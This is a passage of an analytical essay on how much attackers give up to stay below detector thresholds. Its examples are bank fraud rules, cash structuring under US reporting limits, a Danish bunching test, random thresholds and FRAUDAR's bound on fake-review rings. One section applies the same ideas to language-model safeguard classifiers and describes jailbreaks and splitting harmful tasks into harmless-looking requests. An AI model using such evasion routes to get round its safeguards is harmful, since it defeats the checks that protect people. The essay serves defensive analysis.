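# How much an attacker must give up to stay below a detector's threshold

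## What does an attacker give up to stay below a detector's threshold?

Banks, payment companies and language model developers use detectors to find misuse among mostly honest activity. A detector is a rule or model that scores each event, account or text and raises an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. Anyone who wants to misuse the system unnoticed has to keep the score below that threshold, which usually means giving something up. A thief may have to take less than the account holds, wait longer for the money, or spend money to make the theft look like honest activity. A detector can therefore limit damage without catching anybody, provided the attacks that stay below its threshold are small enough or take enough time or money.

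Security researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. The payload is the part of an attack that achieves its aim, such as the money moved or the harmful answer obtained. Evasion means changing an attack so that the detector does not raise an alarm, and the evasion cost is what the attacker spends or loses in order to do so. Write V(x) for the payload of an attack x, C(x) for its evasion cost, S(x) for its score and T for the threshold. The attacker then tries to

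maximise V(x) − C(x), subject to S(x) ≤ T.

A smaller payload already shows up in V(x), so C(x) counts only the rest: money, time, effort.

The literature usually frames the attack a little differently. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who searches for an altered input that fools the model while staying as close as possible to the original. This makes sense for photographs, where the alteration should be invisible, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) argue in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that it makes little sense for payments. There is no clear way to decide whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "perceptible", and a thief cares only about what the switch costs. They therefore value an attack by its utility, the gain minus the cost, which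 is the quantity in the formula above.

Suppose a bank's detector scores each outgoing transfer by its amount in thousands of dollars, adds 3 if the device is new to the bank, and raises an alarm if the total is above 8. A thief has the password to an account that holds 20,000 dollars. Sending it all at once from the thief's own laptop, which is new to the bank, gives a score of 20 + 3 = 23 and sets off the alarm. The most the thief can send in one transfer without setting off the alarm is 5,000 dollars from a new device, or 8,000 dollars from a device the bank already knows.

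### Why the bank cannot simply lower the threshold

Real monitoring is more elaborate, though not always by much. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes both simple and complex systems. (FFIEC is the council of US banking regulators; the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on reporting suspicious money.) In the simplest, software lists every transaction above a dollar amount that the bank's managers have chosen, and staff read the list. Larger banks run automated systems that apply many overlapping rules, or that compare an account with its own history and with similar customers. When there is an alert, employees investigate and decide whether to file a report with the authorities.

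Some newer systems score whole accounts. The model in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) gives each bank account a score between 0 and 1. The bank drops alerts on accounts that score below a lower threshold and sends accounts that score above a higher one to investigators.

A stricter rule would limit the thief with the laptop, but it would also flag more honest customers. If the invented bank lowers its threshold from 8 to 4, the most a thief can send from a new device without setting off the alarm falls from 5,000 dollars to 1,000, but every customer who sends more than 4,000 dollars from their own phone also sets it off. An alarm raised on honest activity is a false positive. The bank has some even at the old threshold, because a customer who uses a new phone to pay a builder 6,000 dollars scores 9. FFIEC gives the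 sale of a house, an inheritance and a gift as examples of legitimate events that can look alarming because they do not fit the account's normal pattern.

False positives are such a burden because crime is rare. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested a machine-learning model with a strict threshold on 1.43 million simulated transactions. The model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, but missed another 1,633 laundering transactions. A simple rule that flagged very large or cross-border payments caught 525, but it raised about 150,000 alerts, and fewer than one in 250 of them pointed to any laundering. The rule therefore caught roughly eight times as many laundering transactions as the model and raised about two thousand times as many alerts. Because these are two different detectors, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the threshold of either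 one moved, but it gives a sense of the tradeoff between catching more laundering and raising more alerts.

*Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of monitoring technology, also reports that rule-based systems produce a large share of false alerts and a huge workload for compliance officers. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) cites a secondhand figure of over 95% false positives for such systems. US institutions filed roughly 167 million of the reports that the law automatically requires for large cash transactions in fiscal years 2014–2023, and the congressional auditor GAO has suggested adjusting the reporting threshold to reduce the number that go unused.

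A defender usually sets the threshold according to how many false positives staff and customers will tolerate. The attacker can then do anything that stays below that threshold without being flagged.

### Shrinking, splitting and disguising

The attacker can use that room in three ways. The simplest is to shrink the payload, which requires no skill or money. The thief with the laptop takes 5,000 dollars and gives up the other 15,000.

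An attacker can avoid even that loss by splitting the money. Two transfers of 5,000 dollars score 8 each, so neither raises an alarm, and four of them empty the account. Investigators use the terms structuring and smurfing for breaking up a large sum to keep each piece under a limit, and US rules treat transactions designed to evade reporting as suspicious in themselves. The invented bank misses the splitting because it looks at one transfer at a time, but it could catch it by adding the transfers up. FFIEC describes filters that look for, say, several cash transactions of around 3,000 dollars that come to 30,000 over 15 days. It also warns that a filter triggered only by daily cash above 10,000 dollars may miss people who stay slightly under. Payment-fraud detectors, as Lunghi and colleagues note, also usually score features that combine many transactions, so the attacker's options depend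 on how the customer has used the account before.

Suppose the bank now scores the total sent in a week. Two transfers of 5,000 dollars from the laptop score 13, so the thief can again take only 5,000 dollars a week. The thief can still split the money across weeks, but each extra week gives the owner another chance to look at the balance. Splitting across accounts also works if the thief has the passwords to several and the bank does not connect them.

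A thief can disguise a transfer by keeping the amount the same and changing something else the detector checks. If making the transfer appear to come from the customer's own device raises the limit from 5,000 dollars to 8,000, the disguise is worth using if it costs less than 3,000 dollars. It may cost far less. For their experiments on card fraud, Kireev and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical attacker would pay 10 cents to change the apparent device type, 20 cents for a new email domain and about 20 dollars for a different type of payment card. Imitating one particular customer's phone would presumably cost more than imitating any phone of the right type. Still, a detector that relies heavily on details this cheap to change will cost a thief little.

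Another disguise is camouflage, in which the attacker adds honest-looking activity so that the whole resembles normal behaviour. Whether it helps depends on how the detector combines its observations. If the invented bank scored the week's average transfer instead of the total, the thief could send one transfer of 19,100 dollars and nine of 100. The average would be 2,000 dollars and the score 5, even though the thief had emptied the account. *TRACK* (2026), a study of laundering detection that treats each account as a collection of transactions, found that averaging can dilute a few suspicious transactions among many ordinary ones. Methods that pick out the most informative transactions kept the evidence, without a matching rise in false alerts as the experimenters added ordinary activity to innocent accounts.

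### A ceiling on every attacker, or a price that some attackers paid

Research on evasion produces two kinds of result that are easy to confuse. An evasion bound is a proven upper limit, under stated assumptions, on the payload of any attacker who stays undetected. A measured trade-off records how much payload particular attacks lost, or the resources they required, in tests against a particular detector.

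The invented bank has an evasion bound once it adds up each week's transfers. The score is the week's total in thousands of dollars, plus either 0 or 3, so the total is never larger than the score. An undetected score is at most 8, so an undetected thief can take at most 8,000 dollars from an account in a week. This conclusion doesn't depend on listing the thief's possible tricks, but it does depend on the bank seeing every transfer and recording the amounts correctly. The bound applies to each account separately, so with ten accounts the limit is 80,000 dollars.

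The argument works because the payload raises the score. For each payload v, let m(v) be the lowest score of any available attack that carries at least v. If m(v) eventually rises above the threshold T, the payload has a ceiling, which is the largest v for which m(v) is at or below T. For the bank that adds up transfers, m(v) is v in thousands of dollars, and the ceiling is $8,000. For the bank that scores each transfer separately, m(v) never exceeds 8, however large v becomes, because the thief can always split the sum into more transfers. Averaging fails in much the same way. In both cases the attacker can lower the score without giving up any payload, and the only limit left is the account balance.

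Measured trade-offs need no such condition, so they are far easier to obtain, but they depend on how good the tested attack was. Kireev and colleagues' main attack used a fast search that always takes the most promising next step. They compared it with a slower search guaranteed to find the successful disguise that makes the attacker give up the least, among the options they allowed. The fast search did as well at least half the time, but on average its disguises made the attacker give up 1.8 times the minimum, and a few required over 100 times the minimum. Running only the fast search would have overstated what a patient attacker must give up. Most studies have no guaranteed minimum to compare against, so it seems sensible to read their measurements as what an attacker gives up using the attacks people have found so far.

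The same paper also describes a fraud model trained to ignore every feature the attacker could change. Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees that no disguise can affect the model's decisions. But accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, on a test where guessing scores 50%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the money lost to frauds that the model would miss even without a disguise.

### Safeguards on language models

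A safeguard is any measure that stops a language model from giving harmful help, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers rely on two main kinds. In trained refusal, the model learns during training to decline dangerous requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give help that its safeguards should block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now sells one underlying model in two forms with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

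A safeguard classifier is a detector with a threshold, and its designers face the same dilemma as the bank. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from an acceptable rate of false positives. They set the thresholds of several Anthropic classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Many other developers use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found this a poor choice for two widely used safeguard models, which best balanced missed harm and false flags at a threshold of around 0.1.

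Where the possible harm is severe, a developer may accept far more false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately built in a "safety margin" by setting its classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the blocking boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard, but users with biology questions were affected much more, because the model launched with almost all such questions blocked. Two months later the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. It says the new version still generally catches harmful requests and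 professional research with dangerous uses. If so, a detector that draws finer distinctions can spare honest users without giving attackers the extra room that a higher threshold would.

The attacker's options also carry over. An attacker can settle for vaguer help, split a task into several requests that each look harmless, or use a jailbreak to disguise the request or the answer. It is much less clear that the condition for an evasion bound carries over. The stolen sum enters the bank's score directly, but a classifier judges how harmful a text looks, and an answer's usefulness to the attacker may or may not show in its wording. Cunningham and colleagues found that jailbreaks that scramble or obscure the text tend to make the model less capable, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. But the loss differed a good deal between the two attacks they measured, and they expect attackers to find new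 ones that reduce capability less.

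## How do launderers move money under a limit, and what if they learn where it is?

The simplest detector for money laundering compares one number with a public limit. When a customer of a US bank deposits or withdraws more than 10,000 dollars in cash in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The report goes into a database that police and tax investigators can search, run by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Treasury set the 10,000-dollar limit by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

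When the limit is public, launderers also know how much they can deposit without triggering a report. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) describes structuring as a common way to avoid the report by the mid-1980s. Congress made structuring a crime in October 1986. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction, or helping to, "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

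Splitting up a transaction to avoid the paperwork is an offence even if the money was honestly earned. Bank staff told GAO that some customers break up large transactions because they don't want to hand over personal details. Prosecutors have to show that the customer meant to avoid the paperwork, which is easier when the limit is well known. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, worried that raising the limit would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew the limit.

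In 1987 the Treasury also closed the easiest route by requiring a bank to treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than 10,000 dollars in a business day. The bank has to count deposits at all its branches and cash machines. This gives the reporting rule a loose evasion bound. A person can deposit at most 10,000 dollars a day at one bank without a report, but over about 250 business days that still allows 2.5 million dollars a year.

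The bound also assumes that the bank knows which deposits belong together. GAO found that some banks record who makes each deposit regardless of the amount, others do so starting at about 500 dollars, and three large banks do so only above 10,000 dollars. Linking deposits made by different people is even harder and requires detectors that examine whole networks of accounts. Similarly, a developer who wanted to add up one person's requests to a language model would have to know which accounts belonged to that person.

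A patient launderer is most likely to be caught, if at all, by the pattern of their transactions. Banks report suspected structuring in a separate suspicious activity report, and FinCEN counted over 500,000 of these in 2023. That count excludes launderers who went unnoticed, and presumably includes some people who had legal money and wanted to avoid paperwork. Regulators have since told banks to be more selective. In October 2025, they clarified that a transaction close to 10,000 dollars does not by itself require a suspicious activity report, according to Particle.news' *Washington Moves to Pare Back Low-Value BSA Reporting With New SAR FAQs*.

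### What splitting costs, and where the limits stand

Each deposit takes somebody's time, and a launderer who recruits helpers has to pay them. Suppose every deposit costs 50 dollars, a figure invented for this example. Moving a sum M in deposits of size a takes M/a deposits, rounded up. Moving 100,000 dollars in deposits of 9,900 dollars therefore takes 11 deposits and costs 550 dollars, or 0.55 per cent of the money. Because of the same-day rule, it also takes one person at one bank 11 business days.

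A launderer needs more deposits to move the same sum when the limit is lower, and inflation has been reducing the real value of the US limit for half a century. GAO puts the 2023 equivalent of the original 10,000 dollars at about 72,880. If the Treasury had raised the limit in line with prices, the launderer could move the 100,000 dollars in two deposits instead of 11.

The limit also affects honest customers. Financial institutions filed 20.9 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2023, and GAO calculates that a limit of 20,000 dollars would have cut that by 65%. In 2023, law enforcement agencies looked at fewer than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years. Even so, an estimated 76% of agencies told GAO that a higher limit would make it harder for them to fight crime. According to the IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026), the agency's criminal investigators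 ran about a million searches of these reports in fiscal year 2025.

Banks and many legislators want the limit raised. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise it to 30,000 dollars. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which a committee sent to the full House in March, would set the same limit and adjust it for inflation every five years. In a June letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called it deeply disappointing that FinCEN had left the limits out of a proposed rule on banks' anti-laundering programmes. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might still raise them. By September, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That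 Know Their Customers* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher limits that would also depend on how long a bank has known the customer.

That month the reporting limit was still 10,000 dollars. If it were 30,000, the launderer in the example would need only four deposits, at a total cost of 200 dollars. That would save 350 dollars, which is trivial compared with the sum being laundered. If launderers pay roughly 50 dollars a deposit, the present limit costs them so little that the case for it has to rest on the leads investigators get from the reports.

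The Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold along the Mexican border. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires money services businesses, such as money transmitters and currency exchanges, to report cash transactions of 1,000 dollars or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico until 1 March 2027. The first version, in March 2025, covered parts of California and Texas and started at just above 200 dollars. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) reports that FinCEN raised the threshold to 1,000 dollars after a court challenge.

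These limits would cost a launderer a significant amount. Moving 100,000 dollars in amounts of 990 takes 102 transactions, which cost 5,100 dollars at 50 dollars each. In amounts of 200, it takes 500 transactions and costs 25,000 dollars, a quarter of the total. But a launderer can avoid these costs by driving to a county the order doesn't cover, which honest customers sending a few hundred dollars home can't be expected to do. FinCEN clearly expects some people to split their transactions, since it encourages businesses to report anyone who seems to be evading the new limit.

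In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold at which financial institutions must keep identifying details on cross-border transfers, Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. The threshold stays at $3,000 instead of falling to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*.

### Thresholds that banks keep to themselves

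In addition to the public limit, banks use their own alert thresholds, which are generally below 10,000 dollars and kept confidential. Jensen and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which larger deposits are more likely to set off an alert, while smaller ones mean the launderer has more deposits to arrange and pay for. A launderer who knows the threshold can stay just under it, keeping both the risk of an alert and the number of deposits low.

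Suppose a bank's threshold is 10,000 dollars, but the launderer doesn't know this and deposits 3,000 at a time. Depositing the 100,000 dollars then takes 34 deposits and costs 1,700 dollars, compared with 11 deposits and 550 dollars for someone who knows the threshold. Knowing it would save this launderer 1,150 dollars, and 23 business days if one person makes all the deposits at one bank. The savings grow with the sum. On 10 million dollars they would be about 116,000 dollars, enough to make it worth offering a bank employee a bribe.

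### Searching for a pile of deposits under the threshold

If launderers have learned a bank's threshold, their transactions should pile up just below it. Economists call this bunching and have used it to study taxpayers who report incomes slightly under the point where a higher rate begins. Jensen and colleagues looked for it at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen works.

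A confidential threshold suits this test better than a public limit. Honest Americans who dislike forms also stay under the public limit of 10,000 dollars, but honest Danes have no reason to stay under a threshold that only the bank knows. A cluster of transactions just below it would suggest that the threshold had leaked.

The hard part is working out how many transactions there would have been just under the threshold if nobody had learned it. Jensen and colleagues estimate this from the rest of the data. They begin by putting each transaction t on a logarithmic scale centred on the threshold T:

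z = ln(t) − ln(T).

A transaction exactly at the threshold has a z of 0, one at half the threshold has −0.69, and one at twice the threshold has 0.69. They sort the transactions into a histogram with a bin boundary at 0 and calculate the share nᵢ of all transactions in each bin i.

They then set aside a window of one bin below the threshold and one, two or three bins above it. They fit a polynomial, a smooth curve that can bend several times, to the bins outside the window (its degree is half the number of bins). Inside the window, the curve gives an expected share for each bin, n̂ᵢ, which estimates what the bank would see if nobody had adapted to the threshold, or what economists call a counterfactual. This estimate is reliable only if the honest distribution is smooth and the launderers have not changed the shares in the bins outside the window.

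The measure of structuring adds up the gaps between the observed and expected shares:

ζ = Σ (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) over the bin below T + Σ (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ) over the bins above T.

ζ adds the surplus transactions below the threshold to the missing ones above it, because a launderer who splits up a large transaction removes it from the bins above. Suppose the curve predicts 12% of transactions in the bin below the threshold and 10% in the bin above, and the bank sees 12.6% and 9.7%. Then ζ is 0.6% + 0.3% = 0.9%.

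A small positive ζ can occur by chance, so Jensen and colleagues test it by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of the same size from their own data, allowing repeats, and recalculate ζ. They do this 10,000 times, and if at least 95% of the results are above zero, they take this as evidence of structuring.

They first tried the method on artificial data that resembled two undisclosed kinds of transaction at the bank Spar Nord, one with about 50,000 transactions a year and the other with about 250,000. To imitate launderers, they removed some transactions from just above the threshold and replaced each with one or more smaller, equal ones in the bin just below. In the larger sample, splitting 0.1% of transactions meant removing 249 and adding 554.

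The table gives ζ in per cent for a window with two bins above the threshold, with the lower limit in brackets.

| Data | 50,000 transactions | 250,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no structuring | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| Simulated, 0.1% split | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% split | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| Spar Nord, 2019 | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |

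When launderers split 0.5% of transactions, the method detected the splitting in both samples. At 0.1%, it detected the splitting only in the larger sample, and not when the window had three bins above the threshold. The bank's real data showed no sign of structuring for any window, so it gave no evidence that anyone had leaked the thresholds.

### How much the Danish result rules out

For the more common kind of transaction, the result is decent evidence that launderers were not using a leaked threshold on a large scale. With the narrowest window, ζ was 0.12% and its lower limit was −0.01%, so the method nearly raised an alarm, but ζ was negative with the wider windows.

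The evidence is much weaker for the rarer kind. A ζ of −3.22% means that the bank saw far fewer transactions just below the threshold, or far more just above it, than the curve predicted. Launderers avoiding a threshold would cause the opposite, so the more likely explanation is that the curve fits these data badly, perhaps because people favour round sums. Jensen and colleagues also ran the calculation at a made-up threshold, where nobody had reason to bunch, and again got a clearly negative result, −1.40%. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 points. A rise of that size in the real data would still have left ζ negative, at about −1.7%, so the method would have missed it. The paper's claimed sensitivity of 0.1–0.5% therefore holds for the simulated data, which follow a smooth curve by design, but may not hold for this part of the bank's data.

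A second test has a similar weakness. In 2020 or 2021, Spar Nord stopped using the threshold for the rarer kind of transaction. If launderers had been staying under it, the amounts should have changed afterwards. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They found no significant difference (p = 0.26), and two months of data gave almost the same result. Longer periods did differ, but they think this is because those periods included part of a Covid-19 lockdown. At 50,000 transactions a year, a month holds only about 4,000, and with samples of that size a gap must be roughly three percentage points to be significant. Launderers who hadn't heard that the threshold was gone would also have kept staying under it.

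Neither test would detect a leak that only a few people used. The 11 deposits in the example above would be too few to stand out among 250,000. The tests would also miss a launderer who knew the threshold and stayed well away from it, because the method looks for a surplus only in the bin immediately below. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge assuming that launderers want to get as close to the threshold as they can and that nobody uses structuring for the very largest transactions, but they test neither assumption.

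Still, if a bank runs this check regularly, knowing the threshold is less useful to launderers even if the check never finds any, because they have to avoid a pile-up of deposits just below it. If a launderer spreads deposits out so that they average 6,000 dollars instead of 9,900, moving the 100,000 dollars takes 17 deposits and costs 850 dollars. Spar Nord also has other rules that can flag transactions below the threshold, so a launderer who learned the threshold would still not know which transactions were safe.

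### Would a random threshold work better?

A bank could also make the threshold impossible to leak by not having a fixed one. Suppose it draws a new threshold for every deposit, with every value between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars equally likely, and flags the deposit if it reaches that value. A deposit of up to 5,000 dollars always passes. For an amount a between 5,000 and 10,000, the chance of passing is (10,000 − a)/5,000, so the amount that gets through on average is

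a × (10,000 − a)/5,000.

| Deposit (dollars) | Chance of passing | Average amount passed (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 |
| 6,000 | 80% | 4,800 |
| 7,500 | 50% | 3,750 |
| 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 |

The launderer does best by depositing 5,000 dollars at a time, as if the bank had a fixed threshold just above that amount. A fixed threshold there would flag every honest deposit of 7,500 dollars, but the random one flags only half of them. If honest deposits were spread evenly between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, the random threshold would raise as many false positives as a fixed threshold of 7,500 dollars. A launderer who knew about that fixed threshold could deposit almost 7,500 dollars at a time, but would still do best at 5,000 under the random one.

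This calculation assumes that the launderer knows the range, cares only about the average outcome, and loses only the deposit if it is flagged. The last two assumptions hardly matter, because a launderer who hates risk, or who faces prison as well as the loss of the deposit, would also choose 5,000 dollars, which always passes. A launderer with a fixed sum to move and plenty of time would choose it too. Moving 100,000 dollars this way takes 20 deposits and costs 1,000 dollars. Raising each deposit to 5,300 dollars would save one 50-dollar trip but lose 6,000 dollars on average.

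It matters a great deal, though, whether the launderer really loses every deposit that the bank flags. Flagging only sends it to an employee, who may decide that it looks fine. If q is the share of flagged deposits that the launderer loses, the average amount kept from a deposit between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars is

a × (1 − q × (a − 5,000)/5,000).

With q = 1 this is the earlier formula, and the best deposit is 5,000 dollars. If employees approve half of the launderer's flagged deposits, the best deposit is 7,500 dollars, of which the launderer keeps 5,625 on average. If they approve two-thirds or more, a launderer who wants to keep as much as possible from each deposit can ignore the random threshold and deposit just under 10,000 dollars each time.

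To a launderer making a single deposit, a fixed but secret threshold looks the same as a random one. If the launderer knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars, the odds in the table apply. The two kinds of threshold differ when the launderer makes repeated deposits. Each deposit that passes under a fixed threshold shows that the threshold is higher than that amount, so the launderer can gradually deposit more and, at worst, lose one deposit to find the threshold. If the bank draws a new threshold every time, the launderer learns nothing about Tuesday's threshold from a 7,000-dollar deposit that passed on Monday.

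Random thresholds also limit what an insider can leak. An insider who reveals a fixed threshold of 9,000 dollars lets the launderer make 12 deposits instead of 20. At a bank with random thresholds, an insider can reveal only the range, unless they can see each threshold before the deposit arrives.

Honest customers would find random thresholds strange. A shop that deposits $7,500 in takings every week would set off about 26 alerts a year, with no pattern anyone could explain to the owner. The bank could exempt shops it knows well, but that would give launderers a reason to buy one of them.

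### Insiders and trial and error

A bank that relies on secrecy has to trust every employee who can see the settings. As evidence that this trust can fail, Jensen and colleagues cite cases at Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and the Estonian branch of Danske Bank in which, they write, employees helped criminals launder money. They don't report that anyone in these cases passed on a threshold. A willing employee can often help launderers more in other ways, such as opening accounts under false names or dismissing alerts, and neither a random threshold nor a test for bunching would prevent that.

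Criminals can also learn about a detector from the outside, and how quickly depends on what they can see. Bank staff review a flagged cash deposit in private, so the customer may not hear about it for weeks, if ever. This makes gradually raising deposits to find the limit slower and riskier than it is in theory, because a launderer can mistake silence for success while the bank is preparing a report. Card fraud gives much faster feedback. The detector scores the payment while the buyer waits, and the shop may cancel it or ask for a different card, so a thief with many stolen card numbers can find out within minutes what gets through.

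Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton point out in *Displacing big data* that the companies that sell fraud detectors keep most of the details secret, and that criminals have adapted anyway. They compare the contest to a Red Queen's race, in which defenders have to keep running to stay where they are. Much of the adapting doesn't involve finding a threshold, because it is often easier to use a route the detector doesn't cover. Some shops, for example, screen online orders carefully but take telephone orders through call centres that have no fraud detector. Hutchings and colleagues report that when detectors got better at spotting airline tickets bought with stolen cards, fraudsters began to pay with stolen loyalty points, or tricked travel agencies into revealing the passwords to their booking systems.

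## How much can a fraud ring do before a graph detector must catch it?

A detector can catch a launderer who recruits ten people to make deposits only by examining how their accounts connect. Computer scientists represent such connections as a graph, a set of points (nodes) with links between them. In a graph of bank transfers, each node is an account and each link is the money one account has sent to another. In a graph of a review site, the nodes are users and products, and each link joins a user to a product they have reviewed.

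Fraud rings leave a recognisable pattern in these graphs. Suppose a seller of fake reviews controls 50 accounts and has promised 20 reviews to each of 500 products. The accounts must write 10,000 reviews, or 200 each, which fills 40% of the 25,000 possible links between these accounts and products. Honest users rarely overlap so heavily, because each of them reviews a few products out of many thousands. The seller can make each account look more ordinary but can't deliver the reviews without creating these links, which raise the detector's score. A bound on evasion depends on this connection between the reviews delivered and the score.

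### How FRAUDAR finds a dense block

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*. Their detector, also called FRAUDAR, looks for the group of users and products with the highest score

g(S) = f(S) / |S|,

where S is the group, |S| is the number of nodes in it, and f(S) is the total weight of the links inside it. Suppose for now that every link has a weight of 1. One user who has reviewed one product makes a group of two nodes with a score of 1/2. Fifty users who have all reviewed the same 50 products make a group of 100 nodes and 2,500 links, which scores 25. Both groups contain every possible link, so a detector that measured only the share of possible links would find them equally suspicious.

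No computer can check every group, because even 100 nodes form about 10³⁰ of them. FRAUDAR instead starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose links to the rest have the least total weight, until no nodes remain. It then reports the highest-scoring of all the groups it passed through.

The shortcut can miss the best group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the group it reports scores at least half as much. Let S\* be the best group and g\* its score. Every node in S\* must have links of total weight at least g\* to the rest of S\*, because removing a node with less would raise the score. Just before FRAUDAR first removes a member of S\*, all of S\* is still present, so that member has links of total weight at least g\*. FRAUDAR always removes the node whose links have the least total weight, so each of the N nodes still present also has at least g\*. Adding up these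 weights gives at least N × g\*, but counts each link twice. The links therefore weigh at least N × g\*/2 in total, and dividing by N gives the remaining group a score of at least g\*/2.

If every review had the same weight, the highest score might go to a set of bestsellers that thousands of honest people have reviewed. FRAUDAR therefore gives each review a weight of 1/ln(d + c), where d is the number of reviews the product has and c is a small constant. Hooi and colleagues set c to 5, so a review has a weight of about 0.37 if the product has 10 reviews and 0.11 if it has 10,000.

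With these weights, camouflage doesn't lower the ring's score. Suppose the ring's accounts also review a hundred popular products each, to look normal. Those reviews link to honest products, so they fall outside the group formed by the ring's accounts and its customers' products. The links inside that group stay the same, and so do their weights, which depend only on how many reviews the customers' products have, so the ring's score doesn't change. If the weights depended instead on how many reviews each account had written, the ring could lower its score by adding harmless reviews. The proof also covers hijacked accounts, whose earlier honest reviews act as camouflage. Detectors that learn their own patterns from a graph have no such guarantee.

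Hooi and colleagues tested this by adding 200 fraudulent accounts and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews covering 2,000 accounts and 2,000 products. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a detector flags most of the guilty and few of the innocent. Once the ring filled at least 4% of its possible links, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 with no camouflage, with two kinds of camouflage, and with hijacked accounts. An older detector, SpokEn, reached 0.9 only above 6%, and only when the ring used no camouflage. A longer version of the paper, *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017), reports that camouflage aimed at popular products could backfire, because the extra reviews created another dense block between the ring's accounts and a few bestsellers.

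### A ceiling on fake reviews

FRAUDAR's guarantee that the group it reports has at least half the best score limits what a ring can do. Let m be the number of accounts in the ring, n the number of products it promotes, and g the score of the reported group. No group in the graph can score more than 2g, so the links between the ring's accounts and products have a total weight of at most 2(m + n)g.

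To turn this weight into a number of reviews, Hooi and colleagues assume that at least a share λ of each promoted product's reviews are fake, since a customer who gained only a few would hardly benefit. Each account reviews a product at most once, so a product has at most m fake reviews and at most m/λ reviews in all. Each fake review then weighs at least 1/log(m/λ + c). Dividing the maximum total weight by the minimum weight of one review gives

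number of fake reviews ≤ 2(m + n) g log(m/λ + c).

For the ring with 50 accounts and 500 products, if λ is 0.5, c is 5 and g is 0.25, the limit is 2 × 550 × 0.25 × log(105), or about 1,280 reviews. That is 5.1% of the possible links, and far short of the 10,000 reviews the seller had promised.

The limit depends weakly on the assumed value of λ, because λ appears only inside the logarithm. If just 10% of each product's reviews have to be fake, the limit rises to about 1,710. At 1% it is about 2,340, so hiding fake reviews among a great many honest ones raises the ring's limit by less than a factor of two.

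For some real sites the bound is very strict. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculate that a ring with 50 accounts and between 100 and 1,000 products has to fill less than 2% of its possible links to avoid detection. That is less than one fake review per product on average. But this data set contains about 90,000 reviews by 82,000 users, barely more than one each, so honest users rarely reviewed several of the same products, and a ring that did would stand out. A site with many enthusiastic reviewers would presumably have a looser bound.

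The limit hardly affects a ring that promotes very few products. If the 50 accounts promote only one or two, the formula allows about 120 reviews, more than they could write even if every account reviewed every product. FRAUDAR's limit therefore wouldn't constrain a restaurant owner who asks 50 friends for a review.

### What counts as being caught

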